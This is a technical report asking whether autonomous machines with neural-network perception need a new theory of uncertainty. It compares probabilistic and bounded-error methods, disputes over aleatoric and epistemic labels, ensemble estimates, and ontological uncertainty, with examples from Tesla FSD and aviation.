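# Does AI-enabled autonomy need a new theory of uncertainty?

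## Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in engineered systems

In engineering, uncertainty is whatever a machine's designers do not know about the machine or its surroundings but must still allow for. An aircraft designer, for example, does not know the strongest gust a wing will meet or how far an altimeter will misread on a given day. Control engineers, who design machines that sense and act, have long described such unknowns with either a probability distribution, which gives the likelihood of each size of error, or a bound, which gives the largest possible error.

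Many of these machines now use neural networks, programs that engineers fit to many examples, to perceive their surroundings. Some researchers argue that such a network introduces uncertainty that neither description can capture, so autonomous machines need a new theory. Others extend the existing descriptions. DARPA, the US military's research agency, seems closer to the first group. Its programme description *Assured Autonomy* states that machine learning techniques "lack the necessary mathematical framework to provide guarantees on correctness". That could mean that a theory of uncertainty is missing, or only that methods of proof are.

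In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, upgraded its investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software, FSD, to a full engineering analysis. FSD watches the road through cameras alone, and Tesla added a degradation detection system to detect when glare or airborne dust has impaired them. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect the poor visibility, or alerted the driver only just before impact. Tesla's own analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine. The agency has since asked Tesla for more information on its design and testing, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01*. The effect of glare on cameras is well known, but the system failed to measure how far the car could rely on its cameras at that moment.

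The same problem arises in aviation. AIN (2024) described a landing aid from the company Daedalean that uses a forward camera to find the runway and reports the aircraft's position relative to it, with uncertainty and validity flags. A pilot can use such a flag only if somebody can say what it means, for instance how often the true position lies outside the stated margin. According to EASA (2026), Europe's aviation regulator, this is harder for a trained model than for ordinary software. Aircraft engineers normally break down what a system must do into smaller and smaller requirements and check each one, but a trained model's behaviour may be difficult to describe fully in that way.

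### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is attributed to chance in the process itself, such as the next throw of a die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the die is loaded. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both with a car. If the same force is applied to the car many times, it will reach a slightly different speed each time because of small effects that nobody can track. This variation is aleatoric. If the car's engineers know only that it weighs between 950 and 1050 kg, that uncertainty is epistemic, because the mass has one value and weighing the car would reveal it. Both kinds can apply to the same outcome, as when an engineer knows that it depends on chance but doesn't know the odds.

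Researchers dispute where to draw the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and whether the distinction is real, but it is useful because the two call for different remedies. Engineers can reduce uncertainty about a car's mass by weighing it, but they can only allow a margin for the next throw of a die. *TRIAGE* (2026) builds a robot controller on this idea. When sensor readings look unlike normal ones, one signal rises and the controller repairs the observation. When the robot moves differently from what its model predicted, another signal rises and the controller adjusts its actions. The paper also computed a pair of such signals for 21,324 detections in a video-tracking dataset and found almost no correlation between them (0.048), so the two carry different information. *TRIAGE* calls the first signal "aleatoric", but the name may not fit, because a problem such as a smeared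 lens is a lasting fault that someone could find and fix.

### The loop and the learned component

Control engineers divide a machine into a plant and a controller. The plant is the physical part, whose variables change over time according to some dynamics. In cruise control, the plant is the car on the road. The controller reads some of the plant's variables through sensors, keeps a running estimate of the rest, and computes an action that motors, brakes or valves carry out.

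Together they form a closed loop, in which the system's actions change what it senses next. If the car brakes, the vehicle ahead looks different in the next camera frame. An error in one reading therefore affects later ones. If the sensor overestimates the gap, the car brakes late. This puts it in positions, and gives it views, that it would not otherwise have had.

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from an engineer specifying it. DARPA's definition covers image classifiers, learned control policies and learned models of the plant, so a learned component can sit almost anywhere in the control loop. In cars and aircraft, it is usually used for perception, where a network turns camera images into estimates such as "the gap is 20 metres". The perception error is the difference between the true state of the world and the component's estimate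 of it.

### Two descriptions of one sensor

A sensor measures the gap to the car ahead. Its reading is *y = d + v*, where *d* is the true gap and *v* is the error. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

An engineer in the probabilistic tradition might state that *v* follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. An engineer in the bounded-error tradition would state only that *v* never exceeds 1.5 m in either direction. Suppose the sensor reads 20 m and neither engineer knew anything about the gap beforehand. The first would conclude with 99.7% probability that the gap is between 18.5 and 21.5 m, while the second would conclude with certainty that it is in that interval.

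With one reading, neither approach has much advantage over the other, but they differ as readings accumulate. Suppose the gap has not changed and the sensor reads 20 m again. If the errors are independent, the probabilistic engineer averages the two readings, and the standard deviation falls to 0.5/√2 m, about 0.35 m. After *n* readings it is 0.5/√*n* m. The bounded-error engineer keeps only the gaps that both readings allow, which is the same interval as before.

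If the second reading were 24 m, the interval method would instead have the advantage. The intervals 18.5–21.5 m and 22.5–25.5 m do not overlap, so no true gap fits both readings and the engineer learns that the bound was false. The probabilistic calculation gives an average of 22 m with the same 0.35 m of spread. Its formula for the spread does not use the readings, so the engineer has to add a separate check to catch the contradiction.

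When the gap changes between readings, both engineers must also carry their description forward in time. *A probabilistic interpretation of set-membership filtering* (Benavoli and Piga, 2015) describes both procedures. In the probabilistic one, the dynamics spread the distribution out, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, narrows it at each reading. If the dynamics are linear and the noise is normal, this procedure is the Kalman filter. In the bounded version, known as set-membership estimation, the engineer keeps the set of all states compatible with the dynamics, the stated bounds and every reading so far. That set can become very complicated, so in practice engineers enclose it in a box, an ellipsoid or another simple shape, which makes the result looser than necessary. Researchers still use both approaches. *Uniform High-Probability ISS Tubes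 for Sampled-Data State Estimation* (2026), for example, builds on work from each and uses a Kalman filter for comparison.

Suppose the true gap must not fall below 10 m, and the controller keeps the reading at 11.5 m or more. If the bound is true, the gap never falls below 10 m, however long the car drives. Under the distribution, when the reading is at the 11.5 m limit, the true gap is under 10 m about once in 740 readings, or once every 74 seconds at ten independent readings a second. The probabilistic engineer can state this rate and decide whether to lower it by keeping a longer gap. The other engineer must plan for an error of 1.5 m at every moment, even if errors that large hardly ever occur, because the bound gives no rate.

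A probabilistic guarantee for each time step can be much weaker than one for a whole run. *Output Feedback Stochastic MPC with Hard Input Constraints* (2023), a paper on control with a Kalman filter in the loop, constructs a set *E* for the error *r* at step *k* such that P(*r*ₖ ∈ *E*) ≥ *p* for every *k* ≥ 0. This is a strong result because the same set works for all time, but the guarantee applies to each step separately. With *p* = 0.99 and independent errors, the chance that the error stays in the set for a thousand steps is about 4 in 100,000.

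Benavoli and Piga prove that a bound is equivalent to the set of all probability distributions on the range. The uniform distribution, in which every value in the range is equally likely, is only one member of that set, so it is a mistake to read a bound as a uniform distribution. After one reading of 20 m, for example, a uniform distribution would give a probability of one sixth that the gap is under 19 m, while the bound allows any probability from zero to one. They also prove that set-membership estimation follows from applying the usual rules of probability to each distribution in the set. The highest expected value over the set comes from a distribution that puts all its weight on one point, which is why reasoning with bounds always leads to the worst case. The two traditions are therefore closer than they look, since one works with a single distribution and the other with every distribution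 on a range. Smaller sets of distributions, or credal sets, lie between them.

Neither calculation shows where the 0.5 m or the 1.5 m comes from. Engineers can get the figure for a radar from physics and bench tests. But the error of a network that processes camera images depends on the scene, so a figure measured on clear days may be useless in glare.

### Pinto's case for new methods

Pinto (2023), in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives one of the more explicit arguments that the older tools are inadequate. Pinto wrote the chapter while at Raytheon and now leads autonomy assurance in the safety office of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

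He first explains why a traditional control system is manageable. Its designers can specify the range of physical conditions in which it will operate, and human operators give it a finite set of well-defined commands. An accurate model of the plant exists, and the controller predicts only a short time ahead, so its predictions stay good. Under these conditions, engineers have a method for each source of uncertainty. They describe component failures by a distribution of time to failure, calculate worst-case running times for software, and handle noise and imprecise models with filtering and robust control, which is the design of controllers that work for every error or model within a stated set.

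Pinto argues that autonomy removes those conditions by giving the machine tasks that people used to do. The machine must now interpret its surroundings, and nobody can write down the function that turns laser echoes or pixels into a fact such as another driver's intention, so engineers approximate it from data. The machine must also plan further ahead. Other agents learn and adapt in response to it, so the rules of its environment can change, unlike the laws of physics. Testing alone cannot solve the problem. Pinto cites a RAND estimate that a self-driving car would need to drive some 10 billion miles to show with confidence that its fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers. He concludes that the traditional tools suit "well-characterized" uncertainty, such as measurement noise and known failure modes, but that epistemic uncertainty "seems to be predominant" in autonomous systems.

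The hedge is appropriate, because Pinto supports the claim with examples and does not measure the share of either kind of uncertainty. His argument also has a gap, because traditional control already deals with plenty of epistemic uncertainty. The car of unknown mass is one example, and Pinto himself lists imprecisely known plant parameters among the things that robust control handles. An engineer can put a trustworthy range on these quantities, but not on the output of an image classifier. Pinto's argument therefore depends on whether anyone has characterised the uncertainty, which is a separate question from whether it is aleatoric or epistemic.

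Antsaklis, by contrast, stresses the continuity between autonomous systems and control systems. *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (2020) defines a system as autonomous, with respect to a set of goals and a set of uncertainties, if it can reach all the goals under all the uncertainties without outside help. An airport train on a closed track faces a small set of uncertainties, and a car in a city faces a far larger one. On this definition, autonomy is a matter of degree, and every autonomous system is a control system. But Antsaklis uses "control system" for any decision mechanism that steers a process towards goals, and he expects higher autonomy to need added methods from artificial intelligence and operations research. One can accept all of this and still agree with Pinto, because the definition takes the set of uncertainties as given, and Pinto's complaint is that designers struggle to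 write that set down for a car in a city.

Pinto's remedy is to specify each component with a contract, which states what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. He writes contracts in a logic that has one operator for the probability an agent assigns to a statement and another for whether the agent knows the statement. An agent knows a statement if it is true in every possible world the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one.

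His example is an air taxi landing at a city pad. The localisation contract guarantees that, unless the weather is harsh, the position estimate is within a permitted error with probability at least α. The landing contract assumes that the vehicle *knows* the probability of a larger error to be at most β. The guarantee meets the assumption if 1 − α ≤ β, so a localiser that is right 99.9% of the time is accurate enough for a landing function that tolerates 0.1%. The vehicle's knowledge matters once a component can fail, because if the vehicle cannot tell whether a fault has lowered the accuracy, it knows only what is true both with and without the fault.

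Pinto then splits localisation into satellite navigation, which works only in uncluttered surroundings, and a ground system, which copes with clutter but has a limited range. The check fails because a vehicle that is among obstacles and out of the ground system's range has no guarantee from either source. Pinto fixes this by also requiring that the area beyond the range be free of clutter. Finding such gaps on paper is useful, though the example assumes a perfect radio link and perfect merging of the two position estimates, and Pinto notes that usable software for checking such formulas seems to be lacking. More important here, the contracts take α as an input, so if the localiser is a neural network, someone still has to establish α by other means.

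### Extension or new framework

None of these sources gives a test for distinguishing a new theory of uncertainty from an extension of an old one, so this report uses the following one. A theory of uncertainty has a way of representing uncertainty, a rule for updating that representation on new evidence and carrying it forward in time, and a rule for deciding what to do. A theory is new if it changes at least one of these three parts, and an extension if it enlarges the model but keeps all three.

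| Tradition | Representation | Updating and propagation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | One distribution | Bayes' rule at each reading; dynamics applied to the distribution | Best expected result, or a cap on the probability of failure |
| Bounded error | A set of possible values | Discard what the reading rules out; dynamics applied to the set | Best worst case |

In the example of the car of unknown mass, an engineer who has grounds for thinking some masses likelier than others can treat the mass as another random quantity, which extends the probabilistic framework. Badings and colleagues survey a different treatment for cases where such grounds are missing. Ordinary Markov decision processes, which model sequential decisions, give an exact probability for each result of an action. The uncertain version gives ranges, which define a set of possible models. If an action leads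 to state A with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and otherwise to state B with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, the lowest possible probability of reaching A is 0.6, because the probability of reaching B cannot exceed 0.4. The machine follows the policy with the best worst-case result across the models in the set. Under the test, whether this treatment counts as an extension depends on which tradition is the starting point. It changes both the representation and the decision rule used in the probabilistic tradition, but it looks like an extension of the bounded-error tradition, with sets of models replacing sets of values.

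Learned perception need not change anything by this standard. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) writes a network's output as the true quantity, for instance a car's position in its lane, plus an error term. As with the distance sensor, proving safety then requires only a bound on that error, not a model of how the network processes images. Any numerical output can be written this way, but it is hard to find a bound that is both true and small enough to be useful. The method also does not cover cases where the network gives no output for an object. In several of the Tesla crashes, the software lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, so there was no reading whose error could be bounded.

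*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) changes the representation of uncertainty. Its network assigns degrees of belief to sets of classes, so it can place belief in "pedestrian or cyclist" without dividing it between the two. Adapting an existing network is a small engineering step, since only its output layers and training objective have to change.

Pinto's contracts also count as a new framework if the starting point is a single distribution, because they add a representation of what the vehicle can and cannot distinguish. He has a fair case that they are new to engineering practice, but they are not new to theory, since he adapts their logic from work that the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published in 1994. To establish that autonomy needs a new theory, someone would have to show that no existing theory can handle learned components, including the theories engineers have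 not yet used.

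## Does the aleatoric-epistemic distinction hold up?

Structural engineers were disputing the two labels before most machine-learning researchers had adopted them. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) define an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatoric if the modeller sees none. On this definition, the label describes the modeller's prospects of reducing the uncertainty, not a property of the world. Two competent engineers could correctly label their uncertainty about the same gust of wind differently because only one of them has access to a better weather model.

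In *Treatment of Uncertainty*, from the National Academies Press, a panel on earthquake hazard compares two models of the same region. One treats earthquakes as random events that occur at a steady average rate. The other contains an uncertain number of faults, each with an uncertain position and state of stress. Geologists know little about such faults, so the two models give about the same total uncertainty and the same average hazard. But the fault model counts much more of that uncertainty as epistemic. The models also give different median hazards, and engineers often use the median. The panel warns that the engineers' decisions then depend on an essentially arbitrary choice of model.

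The same problem weakens Pinto's claim that autonomy brings mostly epistemic uncertainty. For the same camera on the same road, an engineer will find mostly aleatoric uncertainty if they model the camera's errors as random noise, but mostly epistemic uncertainty if they model the lens, the light and the network in detail. We therefore can't infer from the size of the epistemic share that autonomy needs a new theory.

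Still, a label that depends on the model may be clear once the model is fixed. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) takes this view of a coin toss, which is random in most models but not in one that includes the coin's exact physical state. Machine-learning researchers usually fix a model, and they have a formula for splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

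### Splitting entropy in two

The formula measures uncertainty by entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a coin that always lands heads. Suppose a network has parameters *θ*, and the training data leave several settings of them plausible. For an outcome *y*, the formula is

H(*y*) = E[H(*y* | *θ*)] + I(*y*; *θ*)

The left side is the total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the prediction after averaging over the plausible settings. The next term is the average of the entropies from each setting separately, which researchers call aleatoric. The last term, which they call epistemic, is the mutual information between parameters and outcome. It measures how much knowing the right parameters would reduce uncertainty about the outcome, on average.

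Suppose two equally plausible versions of a network process the same image of a shape at the roadside. If both give a 50% probability that it is a pedestrian, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 100% and the other 0%, the average is still 50% and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic. If they give 90% and 10%, the total splits into 0.47 bits aleatoric and 0.53 bits epistemic. The average is the same in all three cases, so the formula captures disagreement between the versions that the average leaves out. The dispute is over whether the two terms really measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, not over the arithmetic, which is an exact identity.

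### Rival definitions

*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) collects seven current definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The paper is mainly about chatbots, which can ask follow-up questions, but the definitions conflict even in much simpler cases.

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Epistemic | How many models still fit the data |
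| Epistemic | How much those models disagree about the outcome |
| Epistemic | How far the input lies from the training data |
| Epistemic | What remains of the total after subtracting the aleatoric part |
| Aleatoric | The error that the best model of the chosen type would make even with infinite data |
| Aleatoric | The spread of the outcome at each input, whatever the type of model |
| Both | Terms by which practitioners communicate which uncertainties they intend to reduce |

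One of their examples is a learner that estimates the bias of a coin. After some training, the learner has ruled out every possibility except that the coin always lands heads or that it never does. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement, it is now at its maximum, because the two remaining models contradict each other completely. The formula gives one bit, the most it can give for a yes-or-no outcome. If epistemic uncertainty means the number of models the learner hasn't ruled out, it is close to its minimum, because only two remain. If it means distance from the training data, it depends on how much data the learner had near this input.

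The conflict is sharper for a learner that has ruled out nothing. If it considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally plausible, the mutual information is only 0.28 bits, so by that measure it is less ignorant than the learner that has excluded all but two possibilities. Mutual information measures how much a learner can expect to learn from the next flip. One flip would settle the bias for the learner with two possibilities left, while the other learner would gain little from one flip and a great deal from a thousand. The gain from one flip and the gain from many are both useful to measure, but they need different names.

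Researchers have a similar disagreement about what counts as aleatoric. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error, called model bias, will remain even with infinite data. Researchers who define aleatoric uncertainty by the best model of the chosen type therefore count this error as aleatoric. Others count it as epistemic because fitting a curve would remove it. A team that treats the error as irreducible may stop looking for a better model. And where epistemic uncertainty is defined as total uncertainty minus aleatoric uncertainty, reclassifying the error changes both estimates.

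### Estimates that rise and fall together

If the formula separated two kinds of uncertainty, some images should score high on one and low on the other. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this with twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It measured the rank correlation between the two scores, which is 1 if they put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 (Kirchhof and colleagues cite them as 0.8 to 0.999). On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, eleven of the twelve methods had correlations of at least 0.93.

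Some of this correlation is unavoidable. Ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so networks also get less training on them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also got a correlation of only 0.15 by pairing an ordinary network's own uncertainty with a separate detector of unfamiliar images. So the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated on these photographs, even though the formula doesn't separate them. But the detector had trained on the kind of image damage used in the test, at the same severity, and its advantage vanished when the damage got worse.

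Later results are mixed. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) used a different method for each kind of uncertainty and still found a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two estimates in one model. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) went further by training one part of the network to predict avoidable errors and another, with its own parameters, to predict persistent ambiguity in the labels. This substantially reduced the correlation on five benchmarks without making the predictions worse. The near-zero correlation in *TRIAGE* is consistent with this result, since its two signals also come from different calculations.

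But the correlation between the two estimates is a poor test of their accuracy. Uncorrelated estimates may both be wrong, and accurate ones will correlate if hard images also tend to be rare. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) applies a stricter test, which requires each estimate to track the true value of its own kind of uncertainty and not the other. A pretrained network's epistemic estimate failed badly, with a correlation of 0.985 with the true *aleatoric* uncertainty, compared with 0.312 for a network trained from scratch.

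This test needs the true values of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which ordinary datasets don't contain. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler, 2026) therefore introduces 13 partly artificial datasets for which these values can be calculated. The calculation still requires a definition of each kind of uncertainty, and none is universally accepted, so the paper reports results under several.

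### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot reduce

Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove, and measure it by mutual information. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the definition and the measure can contradict each other.

The proof uses a world with two regions and a hidden bit *J*, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data come from region 0, where every label is a fair coin flip independent of *J*. The task is to predict a label in region 1, where every label equals *J*. As a rough analogy, region 0 could be clear weather, region 1 glare, and *J* whether a particular network misses pedestrians in glare.

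The labels in region 0 are unrelated to *J*, so they reveal nothing about it, however many there are. Since the label to be predicted is *J* itself, the uncertainty stays at one bit (log 2 with natural logarithms) no matter how much training data arrives from region 0. Knowing *J* would remove all the uncertainty, so the aleatoric term is zero and the whole bit is mutual information. Yet a single observation from region 1 would reveal *J* and remove that uncertainty.

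All of this uncertainty counts as epistemic under the measure, but not under the definition, because more training data never reduces it. If there are only two kinds of uncertainty, it must then be aleatoric, which contradicts the aleatoric term being zero.

Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on which ways of collecting data are allowed, and divides uncertainty into three parts. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the hidden facts. Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data of the same sort. Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty shrinks only with data collected in a different way. This division is an improvement for engineers because they can't tell from a single epistemic score whether they need more miles of the same driving or data from other conditions, such as driving toward the sun.

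The result does not depend on perfect labels. If the label in region 1 matches *J* only 90% of the time, the missing information is 0.368 in natural units, or 0.53 bits, the same as for the two networks that gave 90% and 10%. Each observation from region 1 multiplies an upper limit on the missing information by 0.6, so at most 0.006 remains after ten observations, while observations from region 0 still do not reduce it.

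This depends on the training data having no cases from region 1. If even one case in a million came from there, enough data would reveal *J*, and the definition would hold again. But with the same 90% labels, at least a quarter of the missing information would remain after 780,000 training cases, because on average fewer than one would come from region 1. The practical point therefore still holds for rare conditions and realistic amounts of data.

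One could object that "reducible" only ever meant reducible by some data or other, but Young replies that engineers do take the definition literally in practice. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source, and some researchers validate an estimate by showing that it falls as the dataset grows. That seems right, but it makes the theorem a criticism of this practice. Earlier authors had stated the underlying idea, and Young claims only the proof as new.

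Ordinary data can also make the epistemic term rise. In one simulation it went from 0.0115 with two data points to 0.0145 with 32. Young calls such data harmful, which is misleading. Suppose *J* and the outcome are independent fair bits, and a sensor shows only whether they match. Before the reading, knowing *J* would not help to predict the outcome, so the whole bit of uncertainty is aleatoric. After the reading, *J* determines the outcome, so the whole bit is epistemic, but the outcome is as hard to predict as before. Extra data can't raise total uncertainty on average, so if the epistemic term rises on average, the aleatoric term must fall by at least as much.

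### What an ensemble's disagreement measures

Engineers often estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble. They train the same network several times from different random starting values and treat the disagreement between the copies as the mutual information. Young analyses two situations in which this method fails.

In the two-region world with 90% labels, a network cannot infer *J*, so its best prediction for region 1 is 50%. Every well-trained copy makes this prediction, and the copies therefore agree. To represent the missing information, half of them would have to predict 90% and half 10%. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. Their disagreement was 0.231 after 10 training steps and 0.00035 after 30,000, while the correct value was 0.368 throughout. After 30,000 steps, the entropy formula would attribute almost all of the uncertainty to chance, and an engineer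 who trusted it would conclude that the uncertainty could not be reduced.

A routine calibration check might not help, because if each test case has its own *J*, predictions of 50% come true half the time and count as perfectly calibrated.

Those networks trained on an endless supply of fresh tasks. A perception network more often trains on one fixed dataset, with more parameters than the data can determine. Young's second case is a simple linear model of this kind. The undetermined part of the parameters keeps its random starting values throughout training. How much the copies disagree therefore depends on how widely those values were scattered, and doubling the scatter quadruples the variance even though the data are the same. In simulations with 60 parameters, 20 data points and 256 copies, the variance matched the prediction with a median error of 1.9%. The disagreement measured uncertainty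 correctly only where the starting scatter equaled the true spread of the parameters.

Real ensembles are not linear and lie somewhere between the two cases, so these theorems don't establish how wrong a particular ensemble is. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, measured one ensemble's error directly. All copies in an ensemble learn from the same dataset, so their disagreement can't show how the predictions would have changed with different data. To find out, they generated 20 datasets from a known process, trained ten networks on each, and compared the spread of all 200 with that of an ordinary ten-member ensemble. The ensemble captured only the variation caused by randomness in training. The other methods they tried also gave estimates that were systematically too low.

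Larger networks may make this worse. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites work in which the epistemic estimate vanishes as the network grows.

Jiménez and colleagues advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds. This is a sensible habit but not a guarantee, because in Young's linear case the ensemble can also greatly overestimate epistemic uncertainty.

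### Systematic error that passes for noise

The copies in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer. As a made-up example, suppose a network estimates the gap to the car ahead, and in low sun its estimates average 1.2 m too long, with random noise of 0.5 m. Many such networks also learn to estimate their own noise level from the size of their past errors. They can't separate random noise from systematic error, so the variance they output is the true noise variance plus the square of the systematic error. Here the network would output a noise level of √(0.5² + 1.2²) = 1.3 m.

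This can make an engineer overconfident. If they take the 1.3 m for independent noise and average 100 readings, they will believe the remaining error is about 0.13 m. The true error is still 1.2 m, because averaging reduces only the random part.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a curve that is difficult to fit and almost noiseless on the left, and easy to fit but noisy on the right. The ensemble missed the curve's shape on the left. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty there should have been high and its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty low, but the first was low and the second was high. The same problem appeared with other methods and on a real dataset.

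A more flexible network solves only part of the problem. It removes the error that comes from fitting a line to a curve, but a network that learns from limited data also needs some restraint to keep it from fitting the noise, and that restraint causes systematic errors of its own. The ensemble cannot detect these errors from its own predictions because it has no true values to compare them with. Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias separately, using data kept out of training or expert knowledge. For a car, that means comparing its gap estimates in low sun with those of a better instrument.

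### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. They propose starting from the decision to be made. Given a loss for each combination of action and outcome, the decision-maker picks the action with the lowest expected loss, and that expected loss is the measure of uncertainty. It equals the variance when the task is to estimate a number and the loss is the squared error, and the entropy when the task is to state probabilities and the loss is logarithmic. So there is no need to argue over which measure is right in general.

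Entropy and the expected loss of the best action can rank uncertainty in opposite orders. Suppose that a car braking for nothing has a loss of 1 and hitting a pedestrian has a loss of 100. If the probability of a pedestrian is 50%, the car should brake, and the expected loss is 0.5. If the probability is 1%, the car should still brake, but the expected loss is 0.99, compared with 1.00 for driving on. Measured by expected loss, the 1% case is about twice as uncertain as the 50% case, but its entropy is only 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit.

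Bickford Smith and colleagues find the reducible part by asking how far the measure would fall, on average, if the learner received endless new data. The answer depends on the loss, the learning method and the data-collection policy, so all three have to be stated. In the two-region world, the whole bit is irreducible if the policy samples only region 0, but reducible if the policy includes region 1. The framework could therefore accommodate Young's example a year before Young published it.

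Mutual information becomes an estimate of the reducible part, and sometimes a bad one, because the learner has to predict its future data with its present model, which may be wrong when data are few. Bickford Smith and colleagues found large errors even in tiny problems where they could do all the calculations exactly. Mutual information still works well in practice for choosing which example to label next. Their explanation is that this choice depends on how much the next observation would reveal about the parameters, which mutual information tracks better than it tracks the long-run gain.

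The proposal has drawbacks. Nobody can observe the effect of infinite data, so uncertainty can rarely be divided neatly into reducible and irreducible parts, and its authors suggest giving that division less emphasis. Choosing a loss is also hard when a system serves many purposes, as a car's perception does. The proposal is not a new theory of uncertainty in this report's sense, because it represents belief by one distribution and chooses the action with the best expected result. It builds on work that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1962. Its only departure is to allow learning methods other than Bayes' rule.

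### Faulty labels or a faulty theory?

None of these failures breaks a rule of probability. Young's two-region world uses only probability calculations. Given the evidence, Bayes' rule correctly assigns 50% to the label in region 1, and the same rules show that an observation there provides a full bit of information. The failures arose because researchers reduced a whole distribution to two numbers, called one of them reducible without saying what data would reduce it, and then estimated it with a method that measures something else.

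Probability theory never needed two kinds of uncertainty. *It's all in your head* (2026) defends mathematician Bruno de Finetti's view that probabilities always express a degree of belief, even about chance events. De Finetti proved that if someone considers the order of results in a long series of coin tosses uninformative, their beliefs about the tosses are the same as if they thought the coin had a fixed but unknown bias. A single distribution then covers both their ignorance of the bias and the chance in each toss.

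The National Academies Press panel concludes from this that a rational person should accept the same bet on a coin whether it is about to be tossed (aleatoric uncertainty) or has just landed but is still covered (epistemic uncertainty).

That is correct for a single bet but not for a series. Suppose a car has a 50% chance of missing a pedestrian in glare, and it will meet ten. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing all ten is 1 in 1,024. If a hidden flaw in the network makes the car miss either all ten or none, it is 1 in 2. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen consider this the more important reason to keep the distinction, since lack of knowledge can link events that look independent. This matters especially for a fleet of cars that all run the same network. A joint distribution over the ten encounters fully captures the dependence, but a list of ten separate probabilities omits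 it, so the label "epistemic" is useful as a reminder to check for dependence.

Structural engineers have a related reason to report the two kinds of uncertainty separately. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) considers a structure with an average strength of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, under a load that averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If all four figures are exact, the probability of failure is 0.27%. If the average strength could instead be anything from 45 to 55, the probability of failure is between 0.06% and 1%, and testing the material would narrow that range. Reporting only an averaged probability would hide both the range and the reason to test.

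The earthquake panel also accepts an argument of this kind. New knowledge might raise the estimated hazard after construction, and the owner could then face an expensive refit, while a lower estimate would save little. It can therefore be worth building more strongly at the start. That decision depends on how far the estimate may move during the building's life, which is a narrower question than how much of the uncertainty is epistemic.

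The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are worth keeping as shorthand if authors define exactly what they mean by them, a condition set by Kirchhof and colleagues. For an autonomous car, a useful definition would state which data or design change would reduce the uncertainty, and whether the errors would be correlated across cars or over time.

The trouble with the labels does not support the case for a new theory, but Young's calculation also requires two things that an engineer may lack. It includes *J*, which would be missing from the model of an engineer who had never thought that glare might matter. It also gives *J* a probability of one half, and even an engineer who had thought of glare may have no grounds for choosing one half rather than one in a thousand. These are objections to using a single probability distribution at all, and they would stand even if everyone agreed on what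 "aleatoric" and "epistemic" meant.

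## Situations the model has no place for: ontological and Knightian uncertainty

Uncertainty is ontological when the model leaves out an event that matters, such as glare that the engineer never thought of. It is Knightian when the model includes the event but nobody can justify a probability for it. Some researchers think these cases are a third kind of uncertainty, alongside chance and ordinary ignorance, and that autonomous machines encounter it all the time.

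### An unseen planet

*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2020) uses an imaginary universe of two planets to define ontological uncertainty. Newton's laws give every future position of the planets from their starting positions and speeds. An astronomer could instead observe the planets many times and work out the probability of finding one in any region of space. In the astronomer's model, the uncertainty about a planet's position at a given moment is aleatoric, although the planets follow exact laws. Epistemic uncertainty enters if the planets are lumpier than the equations assume, or if there are too few observations to determine the probabilities.

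Then the planets leave their predicted paths, because a third planet that neither model contains is pulling on them. Gansch and Adee define ontological uncertainty as a model's complete ignorance of some relevant aspect of the system. They admit that its boundary with epistemic uncertainty is blurred, and suggest surprise as a rough way to tell the two apart. A better way is probably to look at what would reduce the uncertainty. Better estimates of quantities already in the model reduce epistemic uncertainty, but ontological uncertainty remains until someone adds what the model lacks, in this case the third planet.

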